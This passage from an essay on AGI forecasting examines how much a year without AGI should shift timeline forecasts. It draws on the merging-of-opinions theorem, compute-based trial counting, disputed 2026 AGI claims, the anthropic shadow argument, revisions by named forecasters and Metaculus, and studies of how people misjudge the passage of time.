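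The main condition is that neither person rules out anything the other considers possible. Mathematicians call this mutual absolute continuity: if one person gives an event a probability of zero, so must the other. Ann and Bob can disagree as much as they like about events to which both give some probability. The theorem measures disagreement by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the future. (The gap is the same measure restricted to events of the form "AGI arrives within u years".)

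QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the full proof, which relies on the likelihood ratio between the two people. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio converges with probability one to a finite value above zero. The distance between their forecasts equals half the average size of the ratio's remaining proportional change, averaged over one person's beliefs, so their forecasts are close once the ratio has nearly stopped changing.

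Two people who see the same evidence can take a long time to agree. In one of QuantEcon's simulations, a sceptic begins by giving heads an 11% chance and an optimist gives it 89%. Both update their beliefs as they watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, the distance between their beliefs has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. In another set of simulations, with the coin's bias drawn from the sceptic's beliefs, the average distance was still 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. Agreement was slowest for coins that landed heads less than four times in a thousand, because the optimist had given such coins almost no probability and needed many tosses to accept them. An optimist about AGI would be in a similar position if AGI were very far off, but would get only one observation a year.

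The theorem seems to contradict the result for constant hazards. Both invented forecasters give some probability to every possible arrival date and zero probability to "never", so they meet the theorem's condition. The theorem then guarantees that, with probability one, they will eventually agree. But the gap between them stays at 0.53 until AGI arrives.

Both are true because "with probability one" means according to the forecasters' own beliefs. Each is certain that AGI will arrive eventually, and the guarantee here means only that they will agree once it does, when they have nothing left to forecast. The chances they give to getting through t years without AGI, 2^(−t/5) and 2^(−t/25), both shrink to zero as t grows. Both forecasters therefore give zero probability to an endless series of years without AGI, so the guarantee does not cover that case.

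The theorem does not rule out agreement on such a path either. The two forecasters with falling hazards also give zero probability to an endless wait, and their gap still shrinks towards zero, because they are learning the same unknown rate from the same record. The pair who give each other's models 10% converge for a similar reason. QuantEcon points out that someone who spreads her belief smoothly over every possible bias of a coin gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 65%. The theorem therefore does not apply to its coin example, and the lecture needs a different theorem to explain why the sceptic and the optimist agree.

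The guarantee becomes useful, at least in principle, if both forecasters give some probability to "never". Suppose again that each gives it 20% and applies her constant-hazard curve to the other 80%. Both now give an endless wait a 20% chance, so the theorem applies to it, and during such a wait they must eventually agree that AGI will never arrive.

On the way there, they disagree more than they did at the start. The gap is 0.43 at first and 0.25 after ten years without AGI, but it grows to 0.58 after thirty. By then the short-timeline forecaster gives AGI only a 6% chance of ever arriving. The long-timeline forecaster still gives it 64%, so she has become the more optimistic of the two. The gap then falls to 0.20 after a century and 0.06 after 150 years. (The theorem allows this kind of detour. QuantEcon gives a small example in which the first of two observations increases the expected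 distance between two people, and the second removes it completely.)

The two distributions do not converge if only one forecaster allows for "never". Suppose the short-timeline forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive, while the long-timeline forecaster gives "never" 20%. The gap between them starts at 0.60. After a century without AGI, the short-timeline forecaster still has a median of five years, while the long-timeline forecaster gives AGI only a 20% chance of ever arriving, and the gap has grown to 0.87. It keeps growing towards 1 for as long as AGI does not arrive.

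## What counts as a year of evidence

The calculations so far treat every year without AGI alike, whether companies train far larger models that year or the field makes no progress. They also assume that everyone will know at the end of the year whether AGI has arrived. Both assumptions are doubtful, and each affects how much someone can learn from waiting.

### Counting growth instead of years

Laplace's rule of succession gives a different forecast if each trial lasts a day instead of a year. Davidson avoids this problem by fitting the first-trial probability to the length of the trial. He also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing ever used to develop an AI system.

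He counts percentage increases in effort because he doesn't know roughly how much effort AGI will take. If it could take anywhere from a thousand to a billion units, going from one thousand to two thousand covers as much of the uncertain range as going from one million to two million. A fixed amount of extra effort therefore counts for less as the total grows.

If an input grows by a fraction g in a year, the number of 1% trials in that year is

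trials = ln(1 + g) / ln(1.01)

Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4% a year afterwards. If total researcher-years grow at the same rates, each year contains about ten and a half trials until 2036 and about four afterwards. A year in which the largest training run doubles in size contains 70 compute trials.

In 2021 his central estimates for the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted trials in calendar years, 8% in researcher-years and 15% in computing. The last two are higher mainly because he expected research inputs to grow fast, which would put disproportionately many trials in the years before 2036. The 15% is also higher because he gave half the weight in that estimate to a late starting date, when the computing needed to run a human brain first became affordable, and a later start leaves fewer failures to count.

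For a current example, take GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that another 400,000 would come into operation, as Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports. If OpenAI trained its next flagship model on all 500,000, with similar chips and for the same length of time, it would use five times as much computing as it did for Astra. (Huang did not say that OpenAI would do this, so the fivefold growth is only an assumption.)

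Fivefold growth is about 162 trials. Suppose the two invented forecasters expected this growth to take two years and based their usual hazards on that pace, 81 trials a year. Suppose also that each trial has the same chance of producing AGI. The table shows what happens if the growth takes one year instead, or does not happen.

| Growth in computing during the year | Trials | Short-timeline forecaster's chance of AGI | Long-timeline forecaster's chance of AGI | Ratio if AGI does not arrive |
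|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| As expected, about 2.2 times | 81 | 12.9% | 2.7% | 1.12 |
| Fast, 5 times | 162 | 24.2% | 5.4% | 1.25 |

Faster growth makes AGI more likely that year, so its absence is more informative. An onlooker who began at even odds would move to 55.5% confidence in the long-timeline forecaster after the fast year, compared with 52.8% after the expected one. A forecaster who is unsure of the chance per trial would also lower their estimate as much after one fast year as after two ordinary ones.

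The long waits also become shorter if growth continues. With constant hazards, reaching 10 to 1 took about 21 years, and at the fast pace it would take half as long. In both cases, the largest training run would have to grow about 18-million-fold. Starting from Astra, that would take the equivalent of nearly two trillion of the GPUs OpenAI used. Better chips would cover some of this, but growth would almost certainly slow first. Someone who counts compute trials should therefore expect later years without AGI to provide less evidence than the next few.

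Compute is an imperfect measure of progress. If researchers discovered a much better training method but nobody trained a larger model, the year would contain no compute trials, which seems wrong. *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* notes that counting trials by compute treats growth in training compute as a key driver of AI progress. Davidson reached his overall estimate of 8% by giving an initial weight of 30% to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible.

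The two forecasters may disagree about the unit. Suppose the short-timeline forecaster counts compute trials and the long-timeline forecaster counts years. If computing grows fast and AGI does not arrive, the year favours the long-timeline forecaster by 1.28 to 1, because only the short-timeline forecaster had raised the chance of AGI. If computing does not grow at all, a year without AGI favours the short-timeline forecaster by 1.03 to 1, because she gave AGI no chance that year and the long-timeline forecaster gave it 2.7%. So an onlooker needs to know what each forecaster expected of a year like that one before counting it against either of them.

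### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended his briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Huang announced that AGI had arrived.

Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. HotNews, in *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”*, contrasts this with the more common definition, which requires an AI to match people at any cognitive task. An AI could satisfy OpenAI's definition years before it satisfies the common one.

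Huang had already declared AGI in March of that year. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI had been achieved, adding that the company would not have to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) reports that few AI researchers accept that definition. Such announcements are hardly evidence that AGI has arrived if executives would make them whether or not it had.

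The best independent evidence about Astra comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzle games. A player gets no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With the second setup, it also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI.

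On its launch page, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, made a similar objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected many failures on open-ended tasks. He pointed to ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. They had agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of them, though according to Diario TI, he estimated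 a few days later that Astra might manage one or two.

The ten tasks are demanding. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. That complaint seems fair if the tasks are used to define AGI, since most people could not do them either. But it does not rescue Huang's claim, which set no criteria for AGI.

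In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This leaves out much human work, including dealing with other people. He was very impressed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than Astra, but called it only "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. If a sympathetic tester thinks a newer model falls just short of this limited definition, Astra probably cannot do nearly all human cognitive work.

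### How much the verdict matters

Whether one model counts as AGI can matter more than many years without AGI. With constant hazards, it takes 14 years without AGI, at 1.12 to 1 each, to cancel the 4.7 to 1 from a single arrival. Two people who agree about everything Astra can do will therefore draw very different conclusions from the same year if one accepts Brockman's view of Astra and the other accepts Marcus's.

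An onlooker may also be unsure whether AGI has arrived. Before the year began, she gave it a 7.8% chance of arriving that year. If she ends the year thinking there is a 10% chance that it has arrived, she should move slightly towards the short-timeline forecaster, because 10% is higher than 7.8%. Her confidence in the long-timeline forecaster falls from 50% to 49.2%. If she instead thinks the chance is only 1%, that confidence rises to 52.4%, nearly as high as if she were certain that AGI had not arrived.

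Different definitions of AGI can make forecasters appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose that in 2026 the short-timeline forecaster gives a median of 2031 for AGI on OpenAI's definition, while the long-timeline forecaster gives 2051 for AGI on ARC Prize's. AI could begin to outperform people at most economically valuable work in 2031 but still need far more practice than a person to learn some new skills until 2051. Both medians would then be exactly right. The likelihood ratio between the two forecasts would be meaningless, because the forecasters gave probabilities to different events.

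It helps to fix the test in advance, as Metaculus does with its lists of criteria, but a precise test can turn out to measure the wrong thing. Astra came close to solving all of ARC Prize's games, which are a precise test, yet ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute relies on its panel's agreement instead of a single test, but the panel may not agree until long after AGI arrives.

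### When recognition comes late

Brockman suggested that people might recognise AGI only in hindsight. According to Information Age, he said that if people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, the answer will be "about this time", and that the AGI might be Astra.

Secrecy could also delay recognition. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem in mathematics. According to AGI Society, the company attributed the solution to an internal model more capable than Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that OpenAI later abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. If the most capable models stay inside companies, outsiders could remain unaware of AGI for months after it arrives.

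Let r be the chance that people recognise an arrival before the year ends. If h is a forecaster's hazard, she gives a probability of 1 − rh to a year in which nobody recognises AGI. The likelihood ratio is then

(1 − r × long hazard) / (1 − r × short hazard)

If people recognise AGI's arrival within the year only half the time (r = 0.5), the ratio falls from 1.12 to about 1.05. The onlooker who started at even odds then moves to 51.3% instead of 52.8%. If they never recognise it within the year (r = 0), the ratio is 1 and her odds stay even.

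If recognition is only delayed, most of the lost evidence is recovered later. Suppose people recognise half of all arrivals in the same year and the rest by the end of the next. After two years with no recognised AGI, the onlooker knows that it did not arrive in the first year, but an arrival in the second would have had only a half chance of being recognised by then. The combined ratio is 1.18, compared with 1.25 if recognition were immediate. She remains about half a year of evidence behind, which matters a great deal after one year but very little after twenty.

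A permanent dispute is worse than a delay because waiting doesn't settle it. If some people keep calling Astra AGI and others keep denying it, the two groups will keep separate records and may never agree on how many years have passed without AGI.

### Arrivals that nobody would survive to record

Survivorship bias is another reason to doubt the record of years without AGI. If AGI killed everyone soon after it arrived, anyone alive to look back would see a history without AGI, however likely its arrival had been.

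*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, makes the general argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. People estimate how often these happen from the traces of past ones, but a planet where a large enough disaster had recently happened would have no one to make the estimate. The paper concludes that the observed record systematically understates how often disasters that destroy observers happen.

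Applied to AGI, the argument is that the onlooker should take her own survival as given. If AGI's arrival were certain to kill everyone within the year, then given that she is alive in January, she was certain to find that AGI had not arrived, whichever forecaster was right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she learns nothing. If only half of arrivals would be fatal that quickly, the ratio is 1.06, and if a tenth would be, it is 1.11. So even if the argument is sound, it makes a large difference only to someone who thinks AGI would probably kill everyone almost at once.

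In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument. He accepts that people could never find that a past catastrophe wiped out all life, but denies that this biases what they infer about catastrophic risk from the historical record.

The argument for counting such years in full is that survival is itself evidence. At the start of the year, the short-timeline forecaster gave an 87% chance that the onlooker would be alive the following January with no AGI, and the long-timeline forecaster gave 97%. When the onlooker finds that this has happened, the likelihood ratio is 1.12 in favor of the long-timeline forecaster, just as it would be if AGI were harmless. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

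Suppose a second observer, on a distant space station, would survive whatever happened on Earth. She could see a fatal arrival, so she should clearly update by 1.12 when none occurs. She and the onlooker know the same facts about Earth and began with the same odds, so it would be strange for them to disagree about the forecasters only because one of them had been in danger.

Thomas's side seems to have the better of the argument. A defender of the shadow can reply that the universe may contain many planets like Earth, and that the onlooker should reason as if she were a random survivor from one of them. If every arrival is fatal, all survivors see the same empty record. But someone who reasons this way considers only the survivors and ignores how many people died, which is what the two forecasters disagree about.

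For most past years the dispute makes no difference. The AI systems of the 1950s or the 1990s could not have killed everyone, so nobody needs to discount the evidence from those decades for survivorship. The dispute could matter for the next few years, if AI becomes capable enough to kill everyone. Someone who accepts the shadow would then treat a quiet year as evidence only against arrivals that people could survive, and could leave her estimate of fatal arrivals unchanged after many quiet years. On Thomas's view, each quiet year should lower both estimates.

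## How forecasters have revised their dates while AGI did not arrive

Forecasters learn other things during a year without AGI, and those things usually move their dates much further than the wait itself. The two effects are easy to separate in Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts because he gives probabilities for fixed dates and explains his changes. He forecasts when AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development, a narrower milestone than AGI. At the start of 2025, he gave this about a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2029 and about 50% by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, he lowered these to about 15% and 45% (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Redwood Research, 2025).

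How much of that came from waiting depends on the chance he had given to the eight months that had passed. He did not publish that figure, but if it was 2%, removing it and rescaling lowers 25% to 23.5% and 50% to 49%. Waiting would then explain about 1.5 of the 10 points he took off the earlier date, and 1 of the 5 he took off the later one. For waiting to explain the whole drop to 15%, he would have needed to give those eight months almost 12%, nearly half his total for four years. That is hard to believe, because later in 2025 he put the chance of Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%.

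In odds, waiting counted against the 2029 date by a factor of 1.09, and everything else he learned counted against it by 1.74.

### Greenblatt's two revisions

Greenblatt had thought it fairly plausible that AI would improve very fast in 2025. One sign would have been a time horizon of eight hours by August on METR's measure, meaning that AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled human eight hours. AI fell short of that, although the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record.

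So he moved his dates later after a year of faster progress than usual. The forecasts that put AGI very early had predicted even faster progress, and they became less credible when it didn't happen.

He estimated that if the horizon doubled every 170 days, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that roughly a 25% chance. Even then, he expected it to take more than another year for AI to automate research engineering, and perhaps three to eighteen months more to automate the rest of AI research. That leaves very little chance of AI automating all AI research before 2029.

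Greenblatt also saw an argument for raising his 2033 figure, since another year on a fast trend is more reason to trust the trend, but he judged it weaker than the evidence against a sudden acceleration. One reader asked whether he was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. That concern about GPT-5 is fair, but he based most of his case on the trend over the whole year.

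By April 2026 he had changed his mind again. In a later post for Redwood Research, he forecast just under 30% by the end of 2028, or closer to 26% for full automation, according to a footnote. If he had given the intervening months another 2%, waiting alone would have lowered his earlier 15% to about 13%. On that assumption, the new evidence more than doubled his odds.

Part of that evidence was a run of models that beat his expectations. He would have treated one or two as ordinary variation, but there were more. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided the results were easy to check. He had expected AI's time horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was about twenty times as long. But he also found that AI's judgement was improving more slowly than its other skills, and that it still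 did "a lot of stupid stuff" when he tried to automate research projects.

His probability for the same date went from 25% to 15% to 26% in about fifteen months, without the milestone arriving. If he had initially given the milestone a 4% chance of arriving in that period, its absence alone would have lowered his probability to 22%. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would miss two large revisions that nearly cancelled out.

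He describes his guesses as unstable and says he moved towards longer timelines during one week just by thinking more. A week of thinking can apparently shift his forecast by as much as several months passing without AGI should.

### The crowd on Metaculus

A median can move later even when the news has been encouraging. One example is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which has much easier criteria than AGI. At the end of August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, a median of 19 April 2027 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. With so much probability on the next few months, this forecast should have moved quickly as time passed without such a system.

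At first, the median did move later. By 30 October, nearly half the time to January had passed, so if the forecasters had spread the 25% evenly over that time, about 11% of the probability should have been ruled out. That alone would move the median to the old 56th percentile, around January 2028, which is almost nine months later than the old median. The median on the question's page was 17 October 2027, six months later than the old one (Anthony, 2020).

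Once 9 January had passed without AGI, the earliest 25% of the probability had been ruled out, so the median should have moved to the old 62.5th percentile, which is about November 2028 if we again assume an even spread between the quartiles. The Metaculus median in 2026 was 3 September 2027, four or five months later than in August 2025 but over a year earlier than the passage of time alone would have put it. Taken at face value, this means the forecasters had become more optimistic about AI even though their date moved back.

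Some forecasters may never have returned to the question, leaving probability on dates that had already passed. In that case, the calculation overstates how much the wait without AGI should have shifted the forecast. The number of forecasters also grew from 1,674 to about 1,800, so part of any shift may come from new people.

The forecast for the "first general AI system" swung more widely. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026), the median moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. In 2026, it was November 2030.

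The October 2025 forecast had a median of June 2033 and quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045, which allow a rough estimate of how far waiting alone moves the median. They imply about an 8% chance that the system arrives in the first year. If it doesn't, the median moves later by enough time to cover another 4% of the original probability. That takes about nine months at the density just before the old median, or two years at the density just after it. The early-2025 forecast may have had a different shape, but if it was similar, waiting accounts for somewhere between a third and most of the 28-month delay.

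80,000 Hours attributes the shift to later dates to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models became much better at mathematics and coding, but not at messier tasks such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of their gains also seemed to come from longer thinking time, which companies could not keep increasing so fast without far more chips. The writer is not very confident in this account. It is plausible, but part of the shift came from time passing without AGI, so disappointment needs to explain only the rest. Waiting cannot explain the later return to 2030.

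### Earlier dates after an uneventful quarter

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, the coding milestone that comes before AGI, moved earlier in three months, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. No Automated Coder arrived during those months. If Kokotajlo had put a 2% chance on one arriving that quarter, and a probability of about 15% a year around his median, waiting alone would have moved his median a little under a month later.

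Two changed assumptions seem to account for most of the shift. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from five and a half months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A crude calculation shows the size of each effect. January 2026 to late 2029 is about 46 months, or 8.4 doublings at the old rate. At the new rate those doublings take 34 months, a year less. Cutting the requirement to a third removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Together the two changes give roughly April 2028, close to his new median. The group's real model is more complicated and lets progress speed up along the way. METR's measurements support the faster doubling, but the lower requirement, which accounts for about a third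 of the shift, is largely a personal impression of one model.

The group's August update reported only slightly shorter timelines. By then, Kokotajlo was also using a different method, comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario and adjusting the remaining dates for the pace so far. He estimated that the world was moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60%, the date would be early 2028. Forecasters using this method learn from a year without AGI by checking how many of the expected earlier steps have happened.

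The group also clarified that its August forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. It admitted in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had not been clear about this before, and that some of its forecasters had already assumed it. For forecasters who had not, the condition may explain part of a move to earlier dates. The group's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 has a similar condition.

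The table compares these revisions with what waiting alone predicts. The last column uses the assumptions given above.

| Forecast | Period | Before | After | Waiting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, AI research automated by the start of 2029 | January to August 2025 | 25% | 15% | 23.5% |
| Greenblatt, same forecast | August 2025 to April 2026 | 15% | 26% | 13% |
| Metaculus, median for weakly general AI | August 2025 to 2026 | April 2027 | September 2027 | November 2028 or later |
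| Metaculus, median for general AI | October 2025 to 2026 | June 2033 | November 2030 | 2034 or 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, median for an Automated Coder | first quarter of 2026 | late 2029 | mid-2028 | under a month later |

Several forecasters moving the same way is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. When Kokotajlo estimated how fast AI's effect on coding speed was doubling, his own evidence suggested about three and a half months, but he settled on five, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. He also used a private estimate from Greenblatt when judging how much AI already speeds up coding. If Greenblatt is wrong about these things, Kokotajlo's forecast will probably be wrong in the same direction.

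Some revisions come from correcting a model rather than from waiting or news. *AI 2027* first used a model that ignored how AI improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Adding this effect moved the forecast one to two years later, according to 80,000 Hours. That shift was larger than the effect of many quiet years in the invented forecaster's rising-hazard curve.

### How people reason about a wait

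If waiting has only a small effect on a forecast, people may misjudge that effect without anyone noticing. Psychologists can detect such errors by asking about problems with a known answer. Falk and colleagues gave 36 psychology undergraduates and 25 high-school students their desk problem, in which the chance of finding a letter at all falls with each empty drawer, while the chance of finding it in the next drawer rises.

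They also used a version about waiting for a bus. A tourist reaches a stop at 11.30 at night, with a 60% chance that the buses are still running. If they are, one is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. If none has come by 11.55, the chance that one will come has fallen to 20%. Each student answered one question about the long-run chance and one about the next drawer or interval. One question used the desk and the other used the bus. One asked for numbers, and the other asked only for the direction of change.

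Of the 61 students, 35 saw that the long-run chance falls and 27 saw that the short-run chance rises, but only 12 saw both. None gave a fully correct set of numbers.

Most of the wrong answers came from holding one number fixed. Some students kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80%, however many drawers turned out to be empty. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted that from the desk's 80% for every empty drawer, which leaves 10% after seven. The correct answer is 33%, so changing too little made the first group's estimate far too high and the second group's far too low.

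The same mistakes are easy to make with AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, 5% in each year. After five years without it, she should give the remaining five years 33% and the next year 6.7%. If she keeps the total at 50%, she will give the next year 10%. If she subtracts 5% for each year that has passed but forgets to rescale, she will give the remaining five years 25%.

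Falk and colleagues think the students treated a probability as a property of the desk rather than a description of their own knowledge. One student compared the search to a lottery, where earlier losses do not affect the next draw. That reasoning works for a constant hazard, but not for the desk, where each search leaves one fewer unopened drawer.

Students did much better when they could see the other possibilities. In a simplified version, the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, so the students could see where the missing 20% was. A third of 54 new students solved it, but none of them solved the bus problem, which has the same structure. In a later survey of 109 students in Jerusalem, more than half the answers to the simplified desk problems were right, and again nobody solved the bus problem. People seem to find it easier to count empty drawers than minutes without a bus. This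 is discouraging for AGI forecasts, where the evidence is also a stretch of time without the event.

### Investors waiting for a merger

Investors have more reason to be careful than students doing puzzles, because they can lose money. In *No News Is News*, Giglio and Shue (2014) studied share prices between the announcement of a merger and its completion. The target company's shareholders receive the agreed price if the deal goes through, but their shares usually fall if it collapses. Investors therefore have to keep judging how likely completion is, often for months.

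The working-paper version by Giglio and Shue (2013) covers 3,414 mergers paid for in cash and 1,963 paid for in shares, from 1970 to 2010. They left out offers with a known expiry date, where everyone could see what the passing of time meant. They estimated the weekly hazard of completion, which for cash deals starts near zero because regulators need time, rises to about 7% around week 20, and falls back to zero by the end of the year. The hazard of withdrawal stays roughly flat. A deal still pending after ten months is therefore much less likely to be completed than one still pending after ten weeks.

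If investors understood this pattern, prices would reflect it and average returns would be the same every week. But cash deals returned about 0.2% a week soon after the announcement and over 0.4% around week 25, and then returns fell sharply. Investors had underestimated the chance of completion when it was high, so more deals completed than they expected and returns were higher. They had overestimated the chance early and late. Giglio and Shue calculate that investors' implied hazards varied 26% less over time than the true ones for cash deals and 27% less for share deals.

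After adjusting for standard measures of risk, a strategy that held deals only in their high-hazard weeks earned 0.64% a month for cash deals and 1.46% for share deals. Holding deals in low-hazard weeks earned −0.06% and 0.17%. The strategy chose its weeks using data from only earlier mergers.

Giglio and Shue tested whether investors were being compensated for extra risk in the high-hazard weeks, but none of the several kinds of risk they checked varied enough over a merger's life to explain the pattern. The mispricing was larger for small and rarely traded companies, where trading costs make it harder for professionals to profit from other people's mistakes. The evidence that investors neglect the passage of time seems good, though the 26% is less certain than the returns because it depends on a model for inferring beliefs from prices.

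The investors' hazard curve was too flat. An AGI forecaster would make the same mistake by quoting nearly the same chance every year when their reasons imply a hazard that peaks and then falls. This is different from giving too little weight to a year without AGI when comparing two forecasters.

### Why other experiments find overreaction

Other research suggests that people are likely to read too much into a year without AGI. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) starts from the idea that people usually know which way evidence should move their beliefs, but not how far, so they treat weak evidence as stronger than it is and strong evidence as weaker. The paper finds that people infer too much from weak signals in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets.

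A year without AGI is very weak evidence. Under constant hazards, it favours the long-timeline forecaster by 1.12 to 1. Suppose an onlooker starts at even odds but treats each such year as favouring that forecaster by 1.5 to 1. After one year she is 60% confident that the long-timeline forecaster is right, when she should be 53% confident. After five years she is at 88%, when she should be at 64%. The 1.5 is an invented figure, but any fixed exaggeration compounds in this way.

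The strength of the evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because a week without a merger is weak evidence too. Even when a live deal has a 7% chance of closing in a given week, a week without a merger favours the view that the deal is dead by only 1/0.93, or about 1.08 to 1. If people overreact to weak signals, investors should have exaggerated this evidence, but they paid too little attention to the passage of time.

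The most likely reason is that the investors received no explicit signal. In a typical experiment on belief, participants see a piece of evidence and have to respond to it. But a merger that has not completed produces no headline, and Giglio and Shue suggest that people neglect the passage of time because it is less vivid than news. If so, people ignore a quiet period until something draws their attention to it, and may then exaggerate what it means.

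How far people revise their beliefs also depends on the question they are answering. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, asked participants to infer a hidden state and to forecast future outcomes from the same information. Participants revised their beliefs about the hidden state too little and their forecasts too much. Similarly, someone following AGI forecasts might change her mind too little about which forecaster is right and still move her own date too far.

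Forecasts of distant events may be especially prone to overreaction. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, a set of slides by Bastianello and Imas (2025), summarises surveys in which people forecast economic and financial variables. Overreaction is the more common error in these surveys, and it grows as people forecast further ahead. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also predicts overreaction when the environment is complex. AGI forecasts are long-range and complex, so on this evidence forecasters who are paying attention are more likely to move their dates too far than not far enough.

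It is much harder to say whether Greenblatt or Kokotajlo overreacted. The bus problem has a correct answer, and thousands of past mergers show how often a pending deal completes. Nobody can calculate in the same way how much the models of early 2026 should have changed anyone's forecast. Overreaction would produce two large revisions in opposite directions, but so would careful forecasting after a disappointing year and then a surprising few months.

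The two groups of forecasters probably face different risks. The AI Futures Project plans to publish regular updates, which makes it hard to forget that time has passed but also easy to read too much into a single quarter. Nobody on a public platform has to return to an old forecast, so the greater risk there is neglect. Most other people think about AGI forecasts mainly when a well-known date passes, such as the one in the title of *AI 2027*.
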